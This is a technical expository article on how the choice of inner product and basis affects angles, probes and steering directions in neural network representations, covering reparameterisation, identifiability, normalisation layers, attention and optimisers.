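# How the choice of inner product and basis shapes linear feature directions in neural networks

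## What is a feature direction, and where does an inner product enter?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, or vectors, and each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature direction is a line or ray in that space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as whether a word is French or refers to a woman. Researchers measure the angles between these directions and project the network's vectors onto them. They also add or remove directions to change what the network does.

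Angles and projections require an inner product, a rule that gives every vector a length and every pair of vectors an angle. Much work on neural networks uses the dot product from school geometry without comment, but there are infinitely many other inner products, and the angle between the same two concepts can be quite different under them. The choice of basis, the set of axes used to describe the vectors, also matters because some researchers treat the axes themselves as the features.

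### Internal vectors and output words

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of this vector at hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer the model holds a final vector λ(x), the embedding of the context x, where x is the text so far. The model also stores a vector γ(y), the unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Multiplying matching entries of λ(x) and γ(y) and adding up the products gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

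P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

The sign ∝ hides a division by the total over all tokens. That total cancels when one compares two tokens, which leaves a simple expression for the log-odds of y₁ against y₀:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

So the difference between two words' unembedding vectors determines how the model chooses between them. This formula holds only at the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) objects to papers that cite theorems based on the formula to support claims about earlier layers. The objection has some force. In studies of sentiment, for example, probing and steering work best in the middle of the network.

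### Three senses of "linear representation"

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, is older than the transformer. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to "queen", and that each relation between words has its own characteristic offset. The pattern was inconsistent from the start. The offsets gave the correct answer to almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions, and Lee and colleagues note that a later set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread late, and Lee and colleagues count five papers using it by 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

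Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings of "linear representation". In the word-pair sense, the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs point the same way. In the probe sense, a linear function of the internal vector predicts the concept, such as whether the next word will be French. In the steering sense, adding a vector to the internal state changes the concept and nothing else. Veitch (2023) said in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that it is not obvious how the three are connected or which is right.

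Park and colleagues connected difference directions to probes at the last layer. If all male–female word pairs share one difference direction, the log-odds formula makes that direction a probe for gender without any training, up to a positive factor that varies from pair to pair. A probe trained on data may differ. If French text were disproportionately about men, training could add a language component to the gender probe, whereas the difference between "king" and "queen" would not include one.

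Steering requires pairs of contexts rather than pairs of words. Changing "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England" should change only the model's predictions about gender. If the embeddings of all such pairs differ along one shared direction, adding that direction raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender. The word pairs and the context pairs therefore give two directions for the same concept, in different spaces.

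A concept doesn't have to be a single line for this to hold. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes "linear" from "one-dimensional". By "linear" he means that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions, and each point on it still defines a direction.

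### Four words in a plane

A small example with made-up numbers shows where the difficulty starts. Take a model with two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four tokens, "king", "queen" and their French equivalents "roi" and "reine", with these unembedding vectors:

king (0, 0), queen (2, 0), roi (1, 1), reine (3, 1)

Going from "king" to "queen" adds (2, 0), and so does going from "roi" to "reine", so the gender direction is W = (2, 0). Going from English to French adds the language direction, Z = (1, 1), for both words in each pair. Both concepts are linear in the word-pair sense. Under the standard dot product, the angle between W and Z is 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.71), even though gender and language are unrelated in this vocabulary, where every combination of the two exists.

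Suppose the context vector starts at (0, 0), so that all four words are equally likely, and someone wants a female word. Adding the gender direction W to the context vector raises the log-odds of female against male by WᵀW = 4, but it also raises the log-odds of French against English by WᵀZ = 2. Adding (2, −2) instead raises the gender log-odds by the same amount without changing the language log-odds.

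| Added to the context vector | king | queen | roi | reine | any female word | any French word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| W = (2, 0) | 0.2% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| (2, −2) | 0.9% | 49.1% | 0.9% | 49.1% | 98.2% | 50% |

W reads gender off the context vector without error, and yet it is a poor vector to steer with.

### Probes and displacements

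A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector is a displacement from one internal state to another. A probe is a covector, a linear function that maps a vector to a number. Software stores each as a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension of the space, so they are easy to confuse.

Units of measurement bring out the difference. Suppose the temperature along a road rises by 2 degrees per metre and someone walks 3 metres. The walk is a displacement, the gradient is a covector, and their product is 6 degrees. In centimetres the walk becomes 300 and the gradient 0.02. One number went up and the other went down, and the product is still 6. The same happens in the four-word example if one doubles the scale of the first axis of the context space. The displacement (2, 0) becomes (4, 0), while the probe (2, 0) becomes (1, 0). Their product remains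 4, but the two lists, which used to be identical, no longer match. They matched only because of the scale on the axis. (Why such changes of scale leave a model's outputs alone is a matter for the next section.)

The product of a probe and a displacement, λᵀγ, therefore needs no inner product, even though it looks like a dot product. It pairs two different kinds of object. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into displacements gives consistent answers under all invertible changes of coordinates, except the rule that sends every probe to zero. An inner product supplies a conversion rule, but that rule is consistent only under changes of coordinates that preserve the inner product.

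In the example, every displacement of the form (2, t) raises the gender log-odds by 4 and the language log-odds by 2 + t. The gender probe determines the first coordinate but not t, so adding W means choosing t = 0.

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one sensor records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read those weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel that carries no information about the classes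 as on the channel that does. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the trace that the signal leaves in the data a pattern. In these terms, a probe is a filter and a displacement is a pattern.

### Inner products, angles and projections

An inner product on d-dimensional vectors takes the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric, positive definite d × d matrix. "Positive definite" means that uᵀMu is greater than zero for every vector u other than zero, so that lengths make sense. Everything else follows from M:

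- the length of u is √(uᵀMu);
- the cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀMv divided by the product of their lengths;
- u and v are orthogonal if uᵀMv = 0;
- the projection of v onto u is (uᵀMv / uᵀMu) u, and subtracting it from v removes v's component along u.

In the ordinary inner product, M is the identity matrix. The cosine between gender and language is then 0.71, and the projection of Z onto W is (1, 0). If M instead has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the cosine drops to 0.50 and the projection shrinks to (0.5, 0), even though the four words have not moved. Another choice of M makes the cosine exactly zero. Park and colleagues define their causal inner product so that concepts that can vary independently have a cosine of zero.

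A single study can mix steps that need M with steps that do not. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. That team averaged internal vectors over each of two sets of prompts and took the difference between the averages. Computing this difference and adding it to the model's state require no inner product, but projecting it out of the state does. Both interventions worked, and the team reported both as evidence for one refusal direction, though only the projection depends on the choice of M.

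Converting a probe into a steering vector depends on M more heavily. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering, gives the formula. For a probe q and a desired change ρ in its reading, the displacement is

δ = ρ M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

This is the shortest displacement that achieves the change, with M as the measure of length. For q = W and ρ = 4, the ordinary inner product returns W itself, and a different M returns (2, −2). (Conventions vary here. M measures displacements of the internal state in this formula, while the causal inner product applies to differences between unembedding vectors. If the two describe the same geometry, one matrix is the inverse of the other.)

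Adding a probe directly to the internal state therefore amounts to using the identity matrix. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "type mismatch" in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and show its effect in a real model, Gemma-3-4B. When they used a probe to push verbs towards the third person, from "maintain" to "maintains", a good deal of probability moved to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, much as it moved to French in the four-word example.

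Probe directions and displacements can differ greatly in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied internal states from models reasoning step by step into runs in which the model had to answer at once. They then trained 150 probes, across 25 tasks and two models, to predict which states would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the average state that produced the right answer and the average state that didn't.

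These figures compare weights with a pattern by cosine, which already assumes the ordinary inner product. The pattern is the probe multiplied by the covariance of the data, which is what the *FishBack* formula gives, up to scale, if M is the inverse covariance. The 0.99 is also less surprising than it looks, because algebra makes the match exact for a probe fitted by least squares. The experiment does show that the choice of M has large consequences for these probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied behaviour and found that, among a continuous range of directions with the side effect on unrelated text held fixed, the best direction for probing a concept was not the best one for steering it.

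### What a basis adds

An inner product determines every length and angle, but it does not determine which vectors are the features. In the four-word example with the ordinary inner product, turning the axes by 45 degrees changes W to (1.41, −1.41) and Z to (1.41, 0), but their cosine is still 0.71. On the old axes, gender (W) lay along one axis and language (Z) was spread over two. On the new axes, language lies along one and gender is spread over two. Someone who treats axes as features would therefore call gender a basic feature on the old axes and a mixture on the new ones, even though no angle has changed. For a general M, the axes can likewise be changed by any coordinate change that leaves M the same.

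Once we choose a basis whose axes are the features, we can still reorder, flip or stretch the axes, but we can no longer rotate them. The numbers a model stores come with axes, but those axes need not mean anything. In theory, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, though Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in practice they are not.

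A basis has exactly d members, which may be too few to give each feature its own. On one popular view, discussed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), networks store far more features than they have dimensions. No inner product can make more than d directions mutually orthogonal, so some of those features would have to have non-orthogonal directions.

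## Why does a model's behaviour not fix the angles between its features?

Training pushes a language model to give high probability to the words that come next in the text. The internal vectors affect the training loss only through those probabilities, and many sets of vectors give the same probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude from this that training does not determine an inner product.

### The derivation

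Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace every unembedding and every embedding by

γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + β and λ′(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logit for token y is

λ′(x)ᵀγ′(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β

The first term is the old logit. The second depends on the context but not on the token, so it shifts every logit by the same amount and cancels in the softmax, leaving every probability in every context unchanged. A change of internal coordinates like this one, compensated elsewhere so that the outputs stay the same, is called a reparameterisation.

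Now take two concept directions u and v, each a difference between unembedding vectors. The shift β cancels in a difference, so u becomes Au and v becomes Av. Their dot product goes from uᵀv to

(Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀAᵀAv

The dot products uᵀv and (Au)ᵀ(Av) are equal for all u and v only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means A is a rotation or a reflection. Any other A changes lengths, and it also changes angles unless it stretches all directions equally. The matrix AᵀA is symmetric and positive definite, so it is a possible choice of M in the inner product uᵀMv, and every possible M equals AᵀA for some A. So for any inner product, some A transforms the vectors without changing the model's outputs, and the ordinary dot product of the transformed vectors gives the same angles as that inner product gives for the original ones.

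### The four words again

In the four-word example, let A = diag(1, k), which multiplies only the second coordinate of every word by k. The gender direction W = (2, 0) does not change. The language direction Z = (1, 1) becomes (1, k), so the cosine between the two directions becomes 1/√(1 + k²). Dividing the second coordinate of the context vector by k compensates for the scaling. The table tracks the context vector (2, −2), which favours the female words without favouring either language. "King" stays at (0, 0).

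| k | queen | roi | reine | context vector | logits of king, queen, roi, reine | cosine of gender and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, −2) | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, −0.67) | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (3, 0.1) | (2, −20) | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0.995 |

The angle between gender and language is 72 degrees at k = 3 and 6 degrees at k = 0.1. Someone who saw only the cosine in the last row would probably conclude that the model hardly distinguishes "female" from "French", but it gives exactly the same answers as the other two models.

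If A instead has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the two directions become orthogonal. With rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), their cosine becomes −0.71. In general, if two directions do not lie on one line, we can choose A to give them any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. We can also choose A to make any d linearly independent directions mutually orthogonal.

Cosines between single word vectors are even less constrained by the model's behaviour than cosines between differences of word vectors, because they also depend on β. Adding (10, 10) to each of the four original word vectors raises the cosine between any two of them above 0.99 but leaves W, Z and the outputs unchanged.

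### How large is the effect in trained networks?

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much the geometry of two small trained networks could change without changing their predictions. In a two-layer network trained on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix D and the final classifier's weights by D⁻¹. Every prediction stayed the same, and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the average change in cosine was 0.05.

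Cain also compared each point's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and reports that roughly 28% of them changed in the Digits network, with an almost identical result for CIFAR-10. But this figure is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either, so it can overstate the share replaced. If two neighbours out of ten change, the overlap is 8/12, and this measure gives 33% rather than 20%. D therefore replaced between 16% and 28% of the neighbours.

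These numbers depend on the choice of D. In the CIFAR-10 network, Cain varied the condition number of D, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1 no cosine changes, and at 20 about 37% of points got a new nearest neighbour. Whitening can require a larger condition number than 20. In the Digits network, the variance of the hidden vectors ranged from 0.015 in the narrowest direction to 36.6 in the widest, so whitening them takes a matrix with a condition number of about 49.

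The experiments are fairly weak evidence about language models, though. Cain inserted a linear map at one layer of a small network, so the network's earlier weights did not have to produce the new vectors, and often they could not have. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative entries to zero. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey that draws on *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear maps that can move from one side of a ReLU to the other are reorderings of the entries and rescalings by positive numbers. Rescalings can change cosines, as diag(1, k) did, but they are a small part of all invertible maps.

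In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) absorbed changes of coordinates into the weights of five real language models. All the changes were rotations, so the study bears on the choice of axes more than on the choice of inner product. A common method for counting the important dimensions in a set of vectors gave a different count after the rotation in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Whether a transformer's weights can absorb other kinds of A depends partly on its normalisation layers, which the next section discusses.

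### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

Researchers had already met the problem in recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorisation, a method that gives every user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Practitioners often then use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are.

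Steck and colleagues found that the meaning of this cosine depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. One common penalty applies only to the product of the user matrix and the item matrix. Multiplying any coordinate of the item vectors by some factor, and dividing the same coordinate of the user vectors by it, then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Rotations and reflections also leave the predictions and the penalty unchanged. Together with rescalings, they generate every invertible matrix, so any invertible matrix can be applied to the item vectors if the user vectors are changed to compensate, as in the derivation above.

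Another common penalty applies to the two matrices separately and leaves only rotations free, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are good measures of similarity. They ran their experiments on simulated data, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. They expected deep networks to have similar problems but did not test any.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the training objective causes the problem. If training forces every item vector to have length one, rescaling is generally ruled out because it breaks this constraint. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because they already contain an arbitrary scaling. The proof has a gap, since stretching one axis while shrinking another can leave some vectors at length one, but the result holds for a large enough set of vectors in general position.

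It is less clear that the constraint reveals anything. "Length one" is defined by the ordinary dot product, so imposing the constraint means choosing that inner product and building it into the training. Bouhsine more or less accepts this and describes every choice of metric as a hypothesis about geometry.

### Could behaviour leave even more open?

The derivation shows that a model's outputs leave at least an invertible linear map undetermined. They might leave more open than that, if two models with the same outputs could have internal vectors that no linear map connects. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this cannot happen under the following conditions:

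- both models use the softmax formula, and the claim concerns only the vectors that enter it;
- both have the same dimension d and give exactly the same probabilities in every context;
- in both models, the same d pairs of tokens have linearly independent unembedding differences (the "diversity condition"), which requires at least d + 1 tokens.

The proof is short. Two models that agree on all probabilities also agree on all log-odds, so for any two tokens

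λ′(x)ᵀ(γ′(y₁) − γ′(y₀)) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

We can collect d of these differences as the columns of two matrices, L′ for one model and L for the other. Then L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x). Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so λ′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀλ(x), where L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is the same for every context. In the four-word example, "king", "queen" and "roi" are enough to satisfy the diversity condition, because their differences (2, 0) and (1, 1) are linearly independent. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues regard the condition as easy to satisfy there in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025).

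*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) later dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. Without them, a linear map still connects the parts of the two models' vectors that affect the logits, but the remaining parts can differ in any way, including non-linearly. Within the parts that affect the logits, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in every model with the same outputs. The angle between two non-parallel steps can still differ between these models.

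Exact equality of outputs is hard to achieve. Marconato and colleagues point out that some sequences never occur in real text, but the softmax gives every sequence a probability above zero, so no model of this kind can match the data perfectly. Near-equality constrains the embeddings much less. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, but whose embeddings are far from linearly related. They rearranged one model's clusters of embeddings and made the unembeddings very long, so that both models are almost certain of the same token. Their image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar effect.

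In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that closeness in logits does guarantee a nearly linear relation between two models' representations. Closeness in logits is a stricter requirement than a small KL divergence, because two models can give very unlikely tokens very different logits with little effect on the KL divergence.

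Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' last-layer representations were closer to being linear maps of one another than those from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but does not test it, because the four models have different outputs. The theorem also compares learned representations only with each other, which *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes from showing that a representation matches the true variables behind the data.

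### A result that seems to fix the angles

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extended these theorems to earlier layers and reached what looks like a stronger conclusion. It found that the internal vectors of two trained models match, up to a small error, after a rigid map (a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts). Rigid maps preserve angles, so this result would nearly fix the angles.

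The result depends on two assumptions, that training determines the model's outputs and that the rest of the network, from the layer in question to the output, barely stretches or shrinks distances. The second assumption excludes the reparameterisations that would change the angles. If some A triples one axis at an intermediate layer, the later layers have to shrink that axis to a third to keep the outputs the same, so they no longer preserve distances. The assumption may hold approximately in some networks, and Nelson and colleagues note that several popular training techniques push networks towards it, but they also call it difficult to test. It concerns how a network computes its outputs, so examining the outputs alone cannot confirm it.

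### What the outputs determine

Under the conditions of Roeder and colleagues, a model's outputs determine its final embeddings up to an invertible linear map, and its unembeddings up to the matching map and a shift. The outputs therefore fix which directions are parallel and how much a given displacement changes given log-odds, along with other quantities covered in a later section. They do not fix the length of any direction or the angle between any two that are not parallel, so they do not fix orthogonality, projections or nearest neighbours either. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) notes that its measure of distance between internal states is unchanged by rotations but generally changes under other invertible maps, even though those maps leave the centred logits unchanged.

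A trained model still has definite angles between its stored vectors, and those angles may well be meaningful. The evidence for that has to come from something other than the model's outputs, such as the architecture or the optimiser.

Another option is to calculate M from the model itself. If changing γ to Aγ changes the calculated M to A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, the two changes cancel and every angle stays the same. The inverse covariance of the unembeddings has this property. Using it as M amounts to whitening the unembeddings, which Cain recommends for a similar reason. But one can compute the covariance with every word counted equally or with common words counted more, and the two versions generally give different angles. Both sets of angles stay the same under every change of coordinates, so invariance alone is not enough to choose between them.

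## Do the architecture and the optimiser single out an inner product or a basis?

Changing coordinates by any invertible A leaves the training loss unchanged, but the architecture may allow only some of these changes, because the network's own layers have to produce the transformed vectors. The optimiser may narrow the choice further by favouring some coordinates over others among networks that compute the same function.

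### Normalisation and the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through one linear map and writes to it through another. If nothing else touched the stream, any invertible matrix M could act on it, with the neighbouring weights compensating. Anthropic's 2023 study of privileged bases, by Elhage and colleagues, describes the stream's freedom in this way. But current models also normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, rescales the state h to a fixed Euclidean length:

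n(h) = √d h / ‖h‖

It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. We can fold the gains into the next weight matrix without changing any output, so we leave them out for now.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that RMSNorm permits only rotations and reflections, up to an overall scale. Suppose h becomes Mh and the next weights compensate through a linear map T, so that n(Mh) = T n(h) for every h. Writing out both sides gives

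M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖ / ‖Mh‖) h

So M⁻¹T only rescales each vector, and because it is linear, it must rescale them all by the same factor. If it doubled vectors along one axis and tripled those along another, it would change the direction of their sum. The ratio ‖Mh‖/‖h‖ is therefore the same for every h, which means M is a scaled rotation or reflection.

A two-dimensional example shows that a linear map applied after RMSNorm cannot always reproduce the effect of a stretch applied before it. RMSNorm sends (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). If a matrix M first triples the first axis, the outputs are (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1.34, 0.45). The first two outputs are unchanged, so the linear map would have to be the identity, but the third output changes.

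Rotating a vector before RMSNorm's normalisation step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, as *SliceGPT* (2024) showed in work on compressing language models. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving that subtraction into a neighbouring matrix.

The ordinary dot product is, up to scale, the only fixed inner product that every rotation preserves. It therefore gives angles in the residual stream definite values, which the loss alone did not. These angles need not measure how concepts are related, because an inner product calculated from the model, such as the inverse covariance of its states, also gives the same angles after every rotation. RMSNorm uses Euclidean length only to set the overall scale. To first order, a small displacement δ changes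 the length of the state h only through hᵀδ, and the resulting rescaling strengthens or weakens everything else in the state. RMSNorm therefore gives a meaning to δ being orthogonal to h, but not to two concepts being orthogonal to each other.

Because the gains act on one coordinate at a time, they can single out a basis, but only if they are not folded into the weights. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if the gains are left in place, and no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. No two coordinates shared all their gains in any of the five public models Sweeney checked. Folding the gains restores every rotation and changes only how the model stores its weights, so the axes matter for someone copying coordinate 17 from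 one model to another, but much less for a claim about what the model computes.

### Can a real transformer carry out a general A at the last layer?

The final vector λ(x) is also the output of a normalisation layer. Normalisation places it on a sphere, which the gains g then stretch along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that the logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid too. A general A would tilt the ellipsoid of final vectors, but the gains can only stretch along the axes. So for most A, the transformation leaves the loss unchanged, but the network cannot implement it.

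The angles between stored unembedding vectors are free all the same. A network can rotate its whole residual stream by Q, choose new final gains g′ and compensate in the unembeddings with

A = diag(g′)⁻¹ Q diag(g)

The new dot products between differences of unembeddings use the matrix

AᵀA = diag(g) Qᵀ diag(g′)⁻² Q diag(g)

Every symmetric positive definite matrix can be written as QᵀDQ, with D diagonal and positive. So if no gain is zero, we can choose Q and g′ to make AᵀA equal to any inner product. The A's that the network cannot carry out differ from these only by a further rotation, which does not change angles.

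In the four-word example, tripling the second coordinate of every word reduced the cosine between gender and language from 0.71 to 0.32. If the normalised context vector is (1, −1), a network can compensate for the tripling by changing its final gains from (2, 2) to (2, 0.67).

Folding the gains into the unembeddings removes this freedom. Folding multiplies each coordinate of γ(y) by its gain, and the resulting vector changes only by the rotation Q. In the example, the folded language direction is (2, 2) in both networks and the folded gender direction is (4, 0), so their cosine stays at 0.71. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Their unembeddings have to rotate with the stream, so the stored angles are fixed as well.

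### Queries and keys

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head turns the state at one position into a query q = W_Q h and the state at another into a key k = W_K h′. The product qᵀk determines how strongly the first position draws on the second. For any invertible Λ, replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K. Then

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk

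The basic design has no normalisation between the weights and the product, so the network can implement every such Λ. Yao and colleagues conclude that no fixed inner product is meaningful for these vectors. If Λ doubles every query, any fixed inner product between two queries quadruples, though the model computes the same function. A Λ that stretches one axis more than another also changes angles.

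They call the set of changes that an architecture permits its "architectural floor", because a claim about what the model computes must hold under at least those changes. The floor depends on where one reads the vectors. For example, Λ does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt cosines measured there.

Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles that depend on position, so Λ has to commute with those rotations. Yao and colleagues show that, if every pair rotates at a different speed, Λ can only rotate each pair and rescale it by its own factor. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves Λ with 128 of its 16,384 degrees of freedom. Λ can still change lengths and cosines, because it can enlarge one pair while shrinking another.

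*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys. If the weight matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct attention matrices, two sets of weights give the same function only if invertible maps like Λ relate them. One such map acts on the queries and keys, and another acts on the values, the vectors that a head copies between positions.

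This freedom has practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs could therefore discard different tokens. (They don't dispute that KeyDiff works.) They suggest measuring the distance between keys by

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's actual queries. This is the mean squared change in qᵀk from swapping one key for the other, and no Λ affects it.

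### Why gradient descent commutes with rotations and Adam does not

Let θ be a network's weights as one long vector, and g the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent takes the step θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Now describe the same network in new coordinates θ′ = Bθ. By the chain rule the gradient becomes B⁻ᵀg, so the new step leads to

Bθ − ηB⁻ᵀg

Plain gradient descent depends on the coordinates used for the weights. If an invertible matrix B changes the weights from θ to Bθ, and the network is rewritten to compute the same function, the gradient changes from g to B⁻ᵀg. A step with learning rate η then leads to Bθ − ηB⁻ᵀg, but to stay equivalent to the old network it would have to lead to Bθ − ηBg. The two agree for every g only if B⁻ᵀ = B, which means B is orthogonal (a rotation, a reflection or a combination of them). A gradient is a covector, like a probe, so an inner product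 is needed to turn it into a vector that can be added to the weights. Plain gradient descent implicitly uses the identity matrix as that inner product.

Gradient descent keeps rotated copies of a network equivalent during training, but not stretched copies. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of doubling W_Q and halving W_K, which leaves their product unchanged but halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles the gradient for W_K. Relative to its size, W_Q then moves a quarter as far in each step, and W_K four times as far. Kim proves that no standard optimiser keeps such copies equivalent at a shared learning rate. When Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a 124-million-parameter model partway through training, the loss hardly changed at the restart, but final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse.

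Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, also depends on how the axes are rotated. It divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size, which on the first step leaves only the coordinate's sign. Suppose the gradient is (4, 1). Gradient descent moves along (4, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (3.54, −2.12), so Adam moves along (1, −1). On the original axes that is (1.41, 0), which is a different direction for the same network and data. Only reordering the axes or flipping their signs leaves Adam's path unchanged.

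Muon, a newer optimiser now used for large language models, treats each weight matrix's gradient as a whole. If the averaged gradient has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon steps along UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient rotates U or V, and therefore rotates the step in the same way.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested whether these differences affect what a network learns. Singh trained pairs of small transformers, called "twins", to add numbers modulo 47. The twins in a pair started as the same function, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. Another pair differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million, to show how much rounding errors could make two runs diverge. After one step of Adam, the rotated twins' logits differed by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed twins' logits. By the end of training, the rotated twins' products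 W_QᵀW_K, which no rotation affects, differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated twins stayed as close as rounding allowed. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore changed the attention computation itself, not just its coordinates.

Singh also compared nine optimisers on recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from partial measurements. The four that preserve rotation symmetry all did better than the five that don't. The worst of the four had an error of 0.313, and the best of the five had an error of 0.337. At larger sizes, two of the nine did not fit this pattern. Giving Adam one shared scale for all coordinates cut its mean error from 0.570 to 0.201. Restoring the rotation symmetry while keeping a separate scale for each row achieved only about 30% of that reduction, so most of Adam's disadvantage on this task came from its uneven step sizes.

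### Outlier coordinates

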